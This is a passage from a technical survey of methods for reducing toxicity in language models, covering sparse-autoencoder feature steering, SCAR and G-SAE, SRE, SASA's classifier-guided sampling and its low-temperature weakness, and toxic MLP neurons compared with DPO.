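The manual check has a different weakness because it relies on Neuronpedia's explanations, which describe the texts that activate a feature, not the effect of adding or subtracting its decoder vector. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found almost no relation between how interpretable they were and how much they improved steering (a rank correlation of −0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled features using annotated datasets instead of explanations from a language model. On AxBench, the benchmark that Jin and colleagues used, this made SAE steering much stronger than in the original tests,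 though still weaker than prompting.

Automatic rankings avoid the manual work but can return features that seem unrelated to toxicity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) ranked the features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE by the difference in their average activation between toxic and non-toxic outputs. According to Neuronpedia, the top five concerned artistic expression, differing values in relationships, medical test results, anger, and vulgar sexual language. Only the last two have an obvious connection to toxicity. The other three may reflect differences in topic between the two sets of texts, in which case this ranking has the same problem as a difference in means. Alternatively, Neuronpedia's explanations of these features may be wrong.

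Liu and colleagues also tested whether higher-ranked features steer better. They kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100, so the ranking is only a rough guide. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a similar ranking to detect toxicity, picking the features that are active much more often on toxic than on clean text. Detection is less demanding than steering because a feature only has to correlate with toxic text and need not cause it.

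*CorrSteer* (2025) addresses the gap between features that detect a concept and features that affect what the model writes. It records activations on generated tokens rather than prompt tokens and correlates them with success at a task. In tests of refusal, social bias and factual knowledge, adding the features correlated with success helped, but steering with those correlated with failure either brought no improvement or did serious damage. *CorrSteer* did not test toxicity, where the results of Goyal and colleagues show that suppression can work.

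### Ablation and three kinds of steering

Goyal and colleagues compared two ways of suppressing a feature f. Ablation sets its activation to zero before the decoder computes the sum. Leaving aside the SAE's reconstruction error, this changes the hidden state to

h′ = h − a_f d_f

The edit is exactly as large as the feature's current activation, so it does nothing where the feature is absent.

Steering subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the current activation. At token j:

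h′_j = h_j − g_j · s · m_f · d_f

Here m_f is the feature's largest activation on the SAE's training data, and s is the steering strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. A strength of 1 therefore subtracts as much of the feature as the most extreme recorded text contained. The switch g_j is 0 or 1 and distinguishes three tiers:

- **Constant:** g_j = 1 at every token.
- **Per-input:** g_j = 1 at every token if e_f · h_k > θ_f for at least one token k of the input, and 0 otherwise.
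- **Per-token:** g_j = 1 only at tokens where e_f · h_j > θ_f.

The vector e_f is the feature's row of the encoder matrix. The threshold θ_f, which is separate from the one inside JumpReLU, is set at a tenth of the feature's largest activation. Raising θ_f to as much as nine tenths of that activation made no significant difference.

Subtracting several features at once can garble the text, so the tiers also differ in how many they subtract. Constant steering uses one feature, per-input steering uses the most active of the triggered features, and per-token steering uses all the features that the token triggers. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a simpler method and chooses the tokens to edit at random.

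### Why constant steering overshoots

Suppose a feature for insults has a largest recorded activation of 10 and a decoder vector of length 1. At a strength of 2, steering subtracts 2 × 10 = 20 wherever it is switched on, and the per-token threshold is 1. The table compares the amounts that each method would subtract from one insulting and one harmless text:

| Text | Token | Activation | Ablation | Constant | Per-input | Per-token |
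|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You total idiot" | You | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| | total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| | idiot | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Thank you" | Thank | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | you | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

At "idiot", ablation reduces the feature's activation from 3 to 0. Constant steering moves the hidden state to about −17 along the feature's direction at "idiot", and to −20 at "Thank", where the feature was inactive. The feature's activation in ordinary text lies between 0 and 10, so the later layers receive a hidden state unlike any they processed in training. Per-token steering also moves the hidden state to about −17 at "idiot" but doesn't change it at harmless tokens.

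Goyal and colleagues chose such a large unit because smaller ones hardly worked. They tried the feature's mean activation and the mean plus two standard deviations, but both were close to zero because the features were inactive on more than 99.5 percent of tokens. For example, if a feature is active on 0.5 percent of tokens, with an average of 3 and a maximum of 10 on those tokens, its mean over all tokens is 0.015. Averaging over only the active tokens would give 3, a reasonable compromise between 0.015 and 10.

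*CorrSteer* comes close to this compromise by scaling steering strength to a feature's average peak activation in successful outputs. Its default setting raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 46 to 60 percent. At double that setting, the rate fell to 7.5 percent and the model became incoherent, so even with this more natural unit, there is limited room to increase the strength.

### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B

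Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity as the average Detoxify score on the challenging prompts, and measured fluency on a random sample of 250 continuations per setting.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Toxicity falls by about 0.14 | Toxicity falls by 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Constant steering | Near zero at layer 5 from strength 2, but almost all text is incoherent from strength 1.5 | 0.11 at strength 2.5, with fluency largely unchanged |
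| Per-input steering | Weaker than constant steering, but much more fluent | Nearly as strong as constant steering; more incoherent text at layer 20 and strength 2.5 |
| Per-token steering | Toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than with per-input steering | The best conditional method at layer 20, but behind per-input steering at layer 10 |

GPT-2 Small reaches a near-zero score only at strengths that turn almost all the text into gibberish, so that result isn't useful. The Gemma result is much more convincing because toxicity fell while the fluency grades stayed about the same. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the difference might come from Gemma's greater size or from its JumpReLU SAEs, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because the models differ in both respects.

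The study also tested five alternatives: DPO, fine-tuning, a prompt asking for non-toxic text, LM-Steer and ProFS. LM-Steer applies a learned transformation to the model's word vectors, and ProFS removes toxic directions from the weights. Constant steering on Gemma beat all five at strengths of 1.5 and above. Ablation did worse than DPO on both models and worse than LM-Steer on Gemma.

Ablation is probably weak because it removes only what one feature contributes at one layer. Other features can contain much of the same information, and later layers can add toxicity. Steering past zero also counteracts those contributions, which suggests that some overshoot is part of why it works.

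Per-token steering can act too late. A model chooses its next word from the hidden state at the current token, so if a feature becomes active only on the insult itself, the edit comes after the model has written the insult. This may explain why per-token steering did worse than per-input steering on GPT-2 Small. Per-token steering did better than per-input steering at layer 20 of Gemma, perhaps because features in late layers respond more to the upcoming word.

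The results for constant steering are also somewhat inflated, because Goyal and colleagues tested each feature separately and reported the one that lowered toxicity the most. A feature chosen without this comparison would probably do a little worse. The choice of toxicity scorer matters less. When they rescored one set of Gemma outputs with the Perspective API, the scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Detoxify's.

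Constant steering at a strength of 2.5 hardly changed accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The largest drops were about 6 percent for GPT-2 Small, on a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 2 percent for Gemma. Yet at this strength, GPT-2 Small could no longer write a coherent sentence. The benchmarks mostly compare the probabilities of given answers and don't require the model to write anything, so stable scores don't show that its text is usable.

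Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the edits erase a model's knowledge of toxic language, which a moderator or teacher might need. They asked Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version, about the history of a swearword and why slurs are harmful, and edited it per token with the base model's SAEs. At strengths of 1 and 2, the answers were much like the unedited model's, except that some offensive words were censored or altered. This is encouraging, but it rests on a manual reading of the answers to three questions and covers only the weakest tier of steering.

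### Feature splitting

A wider SAE, which has a larger dictionary, often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for words beginning with the letter L can split into one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A larger dictionary therefore does not necessarily contain a cleaner toxicity feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages specialised features. Suppose a profane insult consists of one unit of "insult" and one unit of "profanity", along perpendicular directions. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "profane insult" feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same hidden state with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. A wide dictionary has room for such features. The general insult feature may then stay inactive on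 profane insults, in which case suppressing it will not affect them.

For Gemma, Goyal and colleagues repeated constant steering with an SAE of about 65,000 features. With the best single feature from each dictionary, average toxicity was 0.062 higher with the wide SAE than with the one of 16,000 features. They then subtracted all the toxic features that they had found in the wide SAE's layer together, scaled by the average of their separate multipliers:

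h′ = h − s · m̄ · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n)

Here m̄ is the average of the features' largest activations. This cut the gap to 0.01 without harming fluency.

The repair supports the view that the toxic direction had been split into pieces, but part of the improvement may come from the larger edit. If the n decoder vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, their sum is √n times as long as a single vector, so using four features doubles the length of the edit. If the vectors point in similar directions, as split features often do, the edit is even longer. Comparing edits of equal length would show how much the additional features contribute.

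Liu and colleagues turn the same idea into a selection rule. Their method, neighbour integrated feature selection (NIFS), starts from the top-ranked features and adds those with the most similar decoder vectors, even if they rank lower. It weights each neighbour by its similarity. Adding NIFS to four existing rankings on three models raised the detoxification success rate every time, by between 0.02 points on Gemma-2-2B and 4.5 points on Llama-2-7B (from 80.8 to 85.3 percent). On Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the three models, all the gains were below one point. NIFS also can't correct for a poorly chosen starting feature. For example, the top-ranked feature for relationships brought in neighbours about women's health at work and programming errors.

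### SCAR: training a feature on toxicity labels

Instead of searching a finished SAE for toxicity, one can reserve a place for it during training. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, do this with a sparse conditioned autoencoder. Their SAE reads the output of the MLP in layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, and its training loss has an additional term for the first feature:

loss = ‖x − x̄‖² / ‖x‖² + CE(sigmoid(z₀), y)

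Here x is the MLP's output, x̄ is the reconstruction, and z₀ is the first feature's value before the activation function. The label y is the text's toxicity score, from 0 to 1, and is the same for every token in the text. The cross-entropy term CE is small when sigmoid(z₀) is close to y, so the first feature learns to predict toxicity and nobody has to search for a toxic feature after training. The other features learn whatever helps the reconstruction.

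As the model generates text, SCAR replaces the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction and multiplies z₀ by a factor α between −100 and 100. When α was negative, continuations scored about 15 percent less toxic on average and up to 30 percent less after highly toxic prompts. Benchmark scores hardly changed. When Härle and colleagues tried to steer with an SAE trained without labels, the model produced nonsense.

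The Perspective API both supplied the labels and scored the results, so SCAR may have partly learned the API's biases. Taken literally, the formula would also add the toxic direction on clearly harmless text, because z₀ is negative there and multiplying it by −100 makes it strongly positive.

The same group's later method doesn't multiply the feature's current value and so avoids this problem. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, train a guided SAE (G-SAE) with labels in much the same way, but use only the labelled feature's decoder vector d during generation:

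h′ = h + α · (‖h‖ / ‖d‖) · d

A negative α always pushes the hidden state away from toxicity, and the fraction scales the edit to a fixed share of the hidden state's length. At α = −0.2, for instance, the edit is a fifth as long as the hidden state. Applying the edit doesn't require running the SAE.

Härle and colleagues also measured how widely an SAE spreads toxicity over its features. In an ordinary SAE, the best single feature told toxic from non-toxic text with 69 percent accuracy. After they removed it, the next best feature did just as well, so the first had contained nothing unique. With G-SAE, the labelled feature reached 78 percent, and removing it lowered accuracy by 7 points, compared with 17 points in the same test for Shakespearean style. Labels therefore only partly concentrate toxicity in one feature. Härle and colleagues suspect that toxicity is too complex for a single feature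 and might work better as several, such as hate speech and profanity.

G-SAE steered slightly better than a plain difference vector. On a score that averages a toxicity classifier and a judge of language quality, unsteered Llama-3-8B got 0.89, an ordinary SAE 0.95, the difference vector 0.97 and G-SAE 0.98. Both G-SAE and the difference vector need labelled texts, but G-SAE also requires training an SAE, for a gain of 0.01 on this measure.

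### SRE: choosing features from paired prompts

SRE, a form of representation engineering based on sparse encoding, keeps an existing SAE and uses labels only to select features. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) runs pairs of prompts through the SAE, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted. For each feature, it compares the distributions of activations on the two sides, P and Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

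D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)

The sum is zero if the feature has the same distribution on both sides, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. SRE then adjusts only the features with large sums.

Like DeStein, the method depends on good pairs. It also takes more computation than an ordinary steering vector, because the SAE's encoding runs while the model generates text.

The paper tested SRE on refusal, fairness and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2b-it, but did not measure toxicity. SRE raised the refusal rate for malicious requests from 94 to 100 percent, and Contrastive Activation Addition raised it to 99 percent, but the high starting rate left little room for the methods to differ. They differed more in side effects, as the grammar-error measure, averaged over the three tasks, rose from 0.87 to 0.95 with SRE and to 1.18 with Contrastive Activation Addition.

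SRE's advantage in fairness grew when a single vector was used for all three goals at once. SRE then scored 0.944 on fairness and Contrastive Activation Addition scored 0.897, compared with 0.965 and 0.958 when each was used for fairness alone. Selecting a few features per goal probably reduces interference between goals, which could help an engineer lower toxicity without undoing other adjustments.

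## How does SASA use hidden states without editing them?

SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling) changes token probabilities, not hidden states. Before each new token, it runs the most likely candidates through the model, scores the hidden state that follows each one with a linear toxicity classifier, and raises the probability of the candidates with the least toxic scores. Like a steering vector, the classifier uses a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text, but SASA only measures the position of hidden states along this direction.

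### Fitting the classifier

Ko and colleagues used about two million online comments that people had labelled for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a comment as non-toxic only if its label was exactly 0, which gave 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments. The toxic group therefore includes many comments that are only slightly rude.

SASA runs each comment through the model that needs detoxifying and records the final hidden state at the last token. From these it computes the mean of each group, μ_non and μ_tox, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary, separately and together, among comments of the same group. The classifier has two parts:

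w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_non − μ_tox) / 2

b = (μ_non + μ_tox) / 2

The difference μ_non − μ_tox is the simple steering vector from before. Multiplying it by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which comments of the same group differ a lot, because a difference along those directions is weak evidence of toxicity.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers, with means of (1, 1) for non-toxic text and (−1, −1) for toxic text. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Then b = (0, 0) and w = (0.25, 1), so the second number counts four times as much as the first. The hidden state (2, −1) gets a score of 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, on the toxic side. Using the plain difference in means, (2, 2), as the weights would give 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, on the non-toxic side, because it weights both numbers equally despite their different variances.

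SASA uses the signed distance from the boundary, called the margin:

m(h) = w · (h − b) / ‖w‖

The margin is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. The points with a margin of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Ko and colleagues call the toxic side the toxic subspace. In linear algebra, a subspace is a flat set through the origin, so "half-space" would be more accurate.

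This classifier makes the fewest possible errors if the hidden states in each group follow a normal distribution, both groups have the same covariance, and toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. Real hidden states meet these conditions only roughly. These assumptions give a formula for w, so fitting the classifier takes one pass over the comments and a matrix calculation, with no iterative training. An engineer has to repeat the fitting for each new model.

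Accuracy stopped improving at about 500,000 comments. IBM's *SASA*, a demonstration page for the open-source toolkit that Miehling (2026) describes, uses only 100. That is too few to estimate how the 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small's hidden state vary together, so the code ignores directions in which the sample doesn't vary. The demonstration therefore shows how to run SASA but not how well it works.

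### From margins to probabilities

Let zᵢ be the logit of candidate token i, qᵢ its original probability, and mᵢ the margin of the hidden state after the model has read that token. SASA first converts the margins into positive numbers that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

It then looks for new probabilities p that favour tokens with a high sᵢ without moving far from the original probabilities. Ko and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem:

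maximise Σ pᵢsᵢ − (1/β) · KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) and Σ pᵢ = 1

The first term is the expected score of the next token. Ko and colleagues call it the expected margin, although it uses the converted margins. The second term is a penalty that grows as p moves away from q. The setting β acts as the steering strength, because a larger β makes the penalty smaller and lets the method change the probabilities more.

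To solve the problem, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

sᵢ − (1/β) · (log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(βsᵢ) · exp(βλ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every token, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Since qᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ), the solution is

p = softmax(z + βs)

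SASA adds β times the converted margin to each logit and samples as usual. The objective is concave, so the resulting distribution is its only maximum.

The proof guarantees little about toxicity, although Ko and colleagues present it as a theoretical guarantee that other methods lack. It holds for any scores s, including random ones, and covers only the next token, not the whole continuation. Ko and colleagues point out that RAD uses the same formula with rewards from its separate model. The choice between SASA and RAD therefore depends on which method's scores are better, which only experiments can determine.

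The softmax that converts the margins depends only on the differences between them. The term b is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and SASA uses only the direction w, not the position of the boundary. Candidates with margins of 3, 2 and 1 therefore get the same bonuses as candidates with margins of −1, −2 and −3. SASA favours the least toxic candidate even when all of them are harmless or all are toxic.

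### A worked example

Take the earlier prompt "The man was full of", with the same three possible tokens and logits. Suppose the hidden states after "energy", "himself" and the swearword have margins of 1, 0.5 and −1.5. "Himself" scores a little lower than "energy" because it turns the sentence into a mild criticism. With β = 5:

| Token | Logit | Original probability | Margin | Converted margin | New logit | New probability |
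|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy | 3 | 70.5% | 1 | 0.59 | 5.96 | 89.4% |
| himself | 2 | 25.9% | 0.5 | 0.36 | 3.80 | 10.3% |
| swearword | 0 | 3.5% | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.3% |

The swearword becomes about twelve times less likely. "Himself" also loses more than half of its probability, although it isn't toxic, because SASA compares candidates only with one another.

Ko and colleagues give a similar example with Llama-2-7b. The prompt is a hostile message that ends with "I wish you", and ordinary top-p sampling leaves 21 candidates. Among them, "die" has the most negative margin, and SASA lowers its probability from 0.03 to 0.003.

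In a second example, the candidates are five harmless words: "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so". SASA raises the probability of "even" from 4 to 99 percent and lowers that of "and", previously the most likely word, from 58 percent to about zero. The classifier may have detected that "even" leads to a gentler sentence. But the example shows that SASA can almost dictate the next word when none of the options is offensive, which makes the text less varied and can make it less fluent.

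### Why SASA has to encode each candidate

The model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from one hidden state. The margins take more computation because each one depends on the hidden state that follows a particular candidate. SASA has to run "energy" through every layer to find its margin, and do the same for "himself" and the swearword. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so scoring all of them would take about 50,000 such computations for every token of output.

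SASA therefore scores only the candidates that survive top-p sampling. MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language*, a news article about the method, puts their number at roughly ten. To limit the remaining overhead, the toolkit code in IBM's *API reference* copies the key-value cache (stored intermediate results for the text so far) for each candidate and encodes all the candidates in one batch. After drawing a token, it keeps that candidate's results and uses them to compute the next logits, so the chosen token doesn't have to go through the model again. Most of the extra overhead is then in memory.

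Ko and colleagues measured the following totals for the same generation job on Nvidia V100 processors:

| Model | Unmodified | SASA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB |

SASA added 38 percent to the running time of GPT-2 Large but only 7 percent to that of Llama-2-7b. RAD almost doubled Llama-2-7b's running time. However, Ko and colleagues ran all the methods without optimisations such as reusing earlier computations. RAD's design allows such reuse, so a better implementation could reduce its disadvantage.

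SASA also can't choose a token that top-p sampling has already removed from the shortlist. One test prompt ends with the first letter of a swearword. Llama-2-7b completed the word even at β = 500, the highest setting in the study, probably because almost every likely next token completes it.

### Results against RAD

RAD is a good comparison because it uses the same formula and the same kind of training data. Its reward model is a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on the comments that SASA's classifier uses. Ko and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with the Perspective API. The table gives average maximum toxicity at β = 500, with perplexity in brackets:

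| Model and prompts | Unmodified | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, harmless prompts | 0.327 (6.6) | 0.114 (10.1) | 0.083 (12.1) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging prompts | 0.883 (6.9) | 0.383 (10.3) | 0.267 (15.4) |
| Llama-2-7b, harmless prompts | 0.323 (5.1) | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.101 (7.6) |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging prompts | 0.870 (5.3) | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |

SASA reached the lowest toxicity in every row, but its perplexity was higher than RAD's in every row except the last. In that last row, SASA cut the toxic rate from 97 to 45 percent, and RAD cut it to 50 percent.

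Comparing the two methods at equal β is somewhat arbitrary, because β multiplies a different score in each. Comparing them at equal perplexity is fairer, and RAD does better on that basis in most of these tests. On GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts, SASA had a toxicity of 0.191 at a perplexity of 10.2, and RAD had 0.114 at 10.1. Even for Llama-2-7b on challenging prompts, SASA does better only at the strongest settings. At β = 50, SASA had a toxicity of 0.624 at a perplexity of 6.75, and RAD had 0.550 at 6.86. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA doesn't always offer the better trade-off and that the gap is wider on GPT-2. They suggest that a weaker model's hidden states contain less usable information about toxicity.

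That would fit SASA's results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where average maximum toxicity on challenging prompts fell 68 percent, from 0.727 to 0.234, compared with a 51 percent drop for Llama-2-7b. At a perplexity of 7.4, toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD. Ko and colleagues attribute the larger drop on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to its safety training, which may have made toxicity easier to read from its hidden states. But the model also belongs to a later generation and had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

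On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, SASA lowered Llama-2-7b's average maximum toxicity from 0.468 to 0.142 at a perplexity of 6.3. RAD reached 0.264 at a perplexity of 10.5.

SASA reduced some kinds of toxicity more than others. On the challenging prompts, SASA at β = 500 lowered Llama-2-7b's rate of identity attacks from 25 to 2 percent and its rate of threats from 31 to 2 percent. Profanity fell only from 93 to 38 percent, about the same as with RAD. Some of the remaining cases had a single swearword in an otherwise inoffensive sentence, such as one in which a man apologises for his past behaviour and uses a vulgar word for himself. Adding a filter that banned 403 words lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

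### Why SASA fails at low temperature

In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias reran SASA and RAD with the code from IBM's toolkit. At a temperature of 0.1, SASA had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large. These are the average maximum toxicities on the challenging prompts at β = 100, from three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1 and 25 at temperature 1:

| Model | Temperature | Unmodified | RAD | SASA |
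|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.134 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.167 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.1 | 0.547 | 0.149 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1 | 0.341 | 0.129 | 0.331 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.0 | 0.912 | 0.366 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 0.589 | 0.481 | 0.558 |

Saglam and Kalogerias explain that a low temperature makes the token distribution so peaked that SASA's adjustments move little probability away from toxic continuations. This matters in practice because, they argue, low temperatures are common in chat systems, especially in safety-sensitive uses.

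The order of operations in IBM's code supports the explanation. The code divides the logits by the temperature, removes tokens outside the top-k or top-p limit, adds β times the converted margin to each remaining token's logit, and samples. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.) A low temperature therefore widens the gaps between logits before SASA adds its bonus, but doesn't increase the bonus.

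Suppose a provocative prompt makes a swearword the favourite, with a logit of 3, and "energy" is the only alternative, with a logit of 2. As before, their margins are −1.5 and 1, and β is 5:

| Setting | Probability of the swearword before SASA | After SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 73% | 4% |
| Temperature 0.1, no top-p limit | 99.995% | 99.7% |
| Temperature 0.1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

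At temperature 0.1, the gap of 1 between the logits becomes 10. SASA could overcome this gap with a β above about 12 if there were no top-p limit. But the limit removes "energy" from the candidates, and the only one left has a probability of 100 percent whatever the value of β.

One remedy would be to choose the shortlist at temperature 1, add the margins, and only then apply the low temperature. In the example, "energy" would have the higher logit after SASA's adjustment, so the low temperature would make it almost certain to be chosen. SASA would then benefit from a low temperature whenever the shortlist contained a suitable word, but it would also make any preference between harmless words almost absolute.

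A peaked distribution can't be the whole explanation, because RAD worked very well at the same low temperature. IBM's version of RAD also applies the temperature and the shortlist before adding its rewards. The ordinary generation routine then divides the adjusted logits by the temperature a second time. This makes the top candidate after the rewards even more likely to be chosen, but RAD still needs an acceptable alternative on the shortlist.

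The results on AttaQ suggest that SASA often had no such alternative on GPT-2 Large. Raising β from 10 to 500 barely changed its toxicity (0.174 to 0.173) or its perplexity (3.34 to 3.37), as expected if only one candidate usually remained. Over the same range, RAD's toxicity fell from 0.156 to 0.045 and its perplexity rose from 3.4 to 18.2, so RAD must have had more candidates. Perhaps the two methods ran with different limits on candidates, for example top-p for SASA and top-k for RAD.

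At temperature 0.1, SASA still had an effect on at least one model, Gemma 2-2B. A β of 300 lowered average maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts to 0.397, but raised perplexity from 3.4 to 6.2. RAD achieved a similar reduction, to 0.380, at a perplexity of 3.5.

At temperature 1, the rerun closely reproduced the original SASA results for GPT-2 Large. With β = 100, Saglam and Kalogerias measured a toxicity of 0.448 and Ko and colleagues had measured 0.433, both at a perplexity of 13.6. RAD's toxicity was much lower in the rerun than in the original study (0.366 instead of 0.596), but its perplexity was higher (12.2 instead of 7.6). Saglam and Kalogerias say that IBM's optimised version of RAD performed better in their tests than the original code. With this version, RAD had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than SASA at the same β.

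SASA lowered toxicity on Qwen3-4B only from 0.589 to 0.558 at temperature 1, and temperature doesn't explain this weak result either. The classifier may separate toxic from non-toxic text less well in Qwen's hidden states, or the margins of competing candidates may be too similar for a β of 100 to matter. Measuring the classifier's accuracy and the spread of the margins on Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

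## Which layers and components should be edited?

SASA uses the final hidden state, but activations can be edited almost anywhere in the network. In LLaMA-3-8B, an engineer can choose among 32 layers of the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads (32 per layer) and hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and must also decide which token positions to edit.

### What an edit leaves for later layers

An edit after the last layer works like the weighted word filter described earlier. No later layer can undo the edit or adjust to it. The network has already computed how the sentence should continue, so the edit only changes which word comes next.

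After an edit in the middle of the network, the remaining layers can produce a different continuation, such as a polite objection rather than the same insult with one word replaced. They can also amplify or cancel the edit, which makes the result harder to predict. In the first few layers, hidden states mostly represent individual words, so an edit there affects "idiot" in much the same way whether the writer is insulting someone or reporting an insult.

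Depth also determines which tokens can be edited to affect the output. An edit to the prompt's tokens after layer 10 can influence later tokens through attention from layer 11 onward. No attention follows the last layer, so an edit there affects the next word only if it is made to the last token. Activation Addition edits tokens near the start of the prompt, and Contrastive Activation Addition edits every token after the prompt. The method in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) edits the newest token at each step of generation. Editing only generated tokens leaves the prompt's hidden states intact, which matters because editing the prompt can make the model misinterpret what the user wrote.

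The choice of component determines how narrow the edit is. A vector added to the residual stream changes the input to every later component. Editing a head changes only the information which that head brings in from other tokens. Editing an MLP neuron is narrower still, because each neuron i adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the stream, multiplied by an activation mᵢ:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,  with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

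The vector kᵢ determines when the neuron is active, and σ is a fixed function that passes positive values and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a more complicated formula for mᵢ, but the sum has the same form. Scaling down mᵢ weakens that neuron's contribution without changing the others.

### How much do toxic neurons explain?

Early evidence suggested that a small number of MLP neurons produce much of a model's toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over each comment's tokens, to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94 percent accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose vectors vᵢ had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's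 vector.

Multiplying such a vector by the model's token vectors shows which words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 19 promotes swearwords, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the vector of the layer 19 neuron from the last layer's hidden state lowered average toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245, and DPO training lowered it to 0.208.

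DPO barely changed the vectors of the toxic neurons (cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99), but small changes throughout the network shifted the hidden states so that these neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the neurons, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, edited such neurons directly in models with up to 40 billion parameters. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences through each model and recorded every neuron's strongest response to each sentence. The neuron's AUROC is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their method, AURA, multiplies the output of every neuron above 0.5 by

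2 × (1 − AUROC)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 therefore keeps 80 percent of its output, and one with 0.9 keeps 20 percent. On the model MPT-7B, AURA reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.333 to 0.187 and raised perplexity from 5.98 to 6.32. Setting the same neurons to zero raised perplexity above 1,000. Damping randomly chosen neurons hardly changed toxicity, so the ranking finds neurons that affect it. Suau and colleagues searched only the layers outside attention, so their results don't show whether neurons are a better target than attention heads. *SGM* (2025) applies the same formula to models that also process images, but damps only neurons above a chosen AUROC threshold.

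Later work confirmed that toxic neurons exist but found that they explain little of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to measure their effect. They took the original model, gave selected neurons the average activations that they have after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts:

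| Model | Unmodified | 256 most toxic neurons patched | About half of all neurons patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

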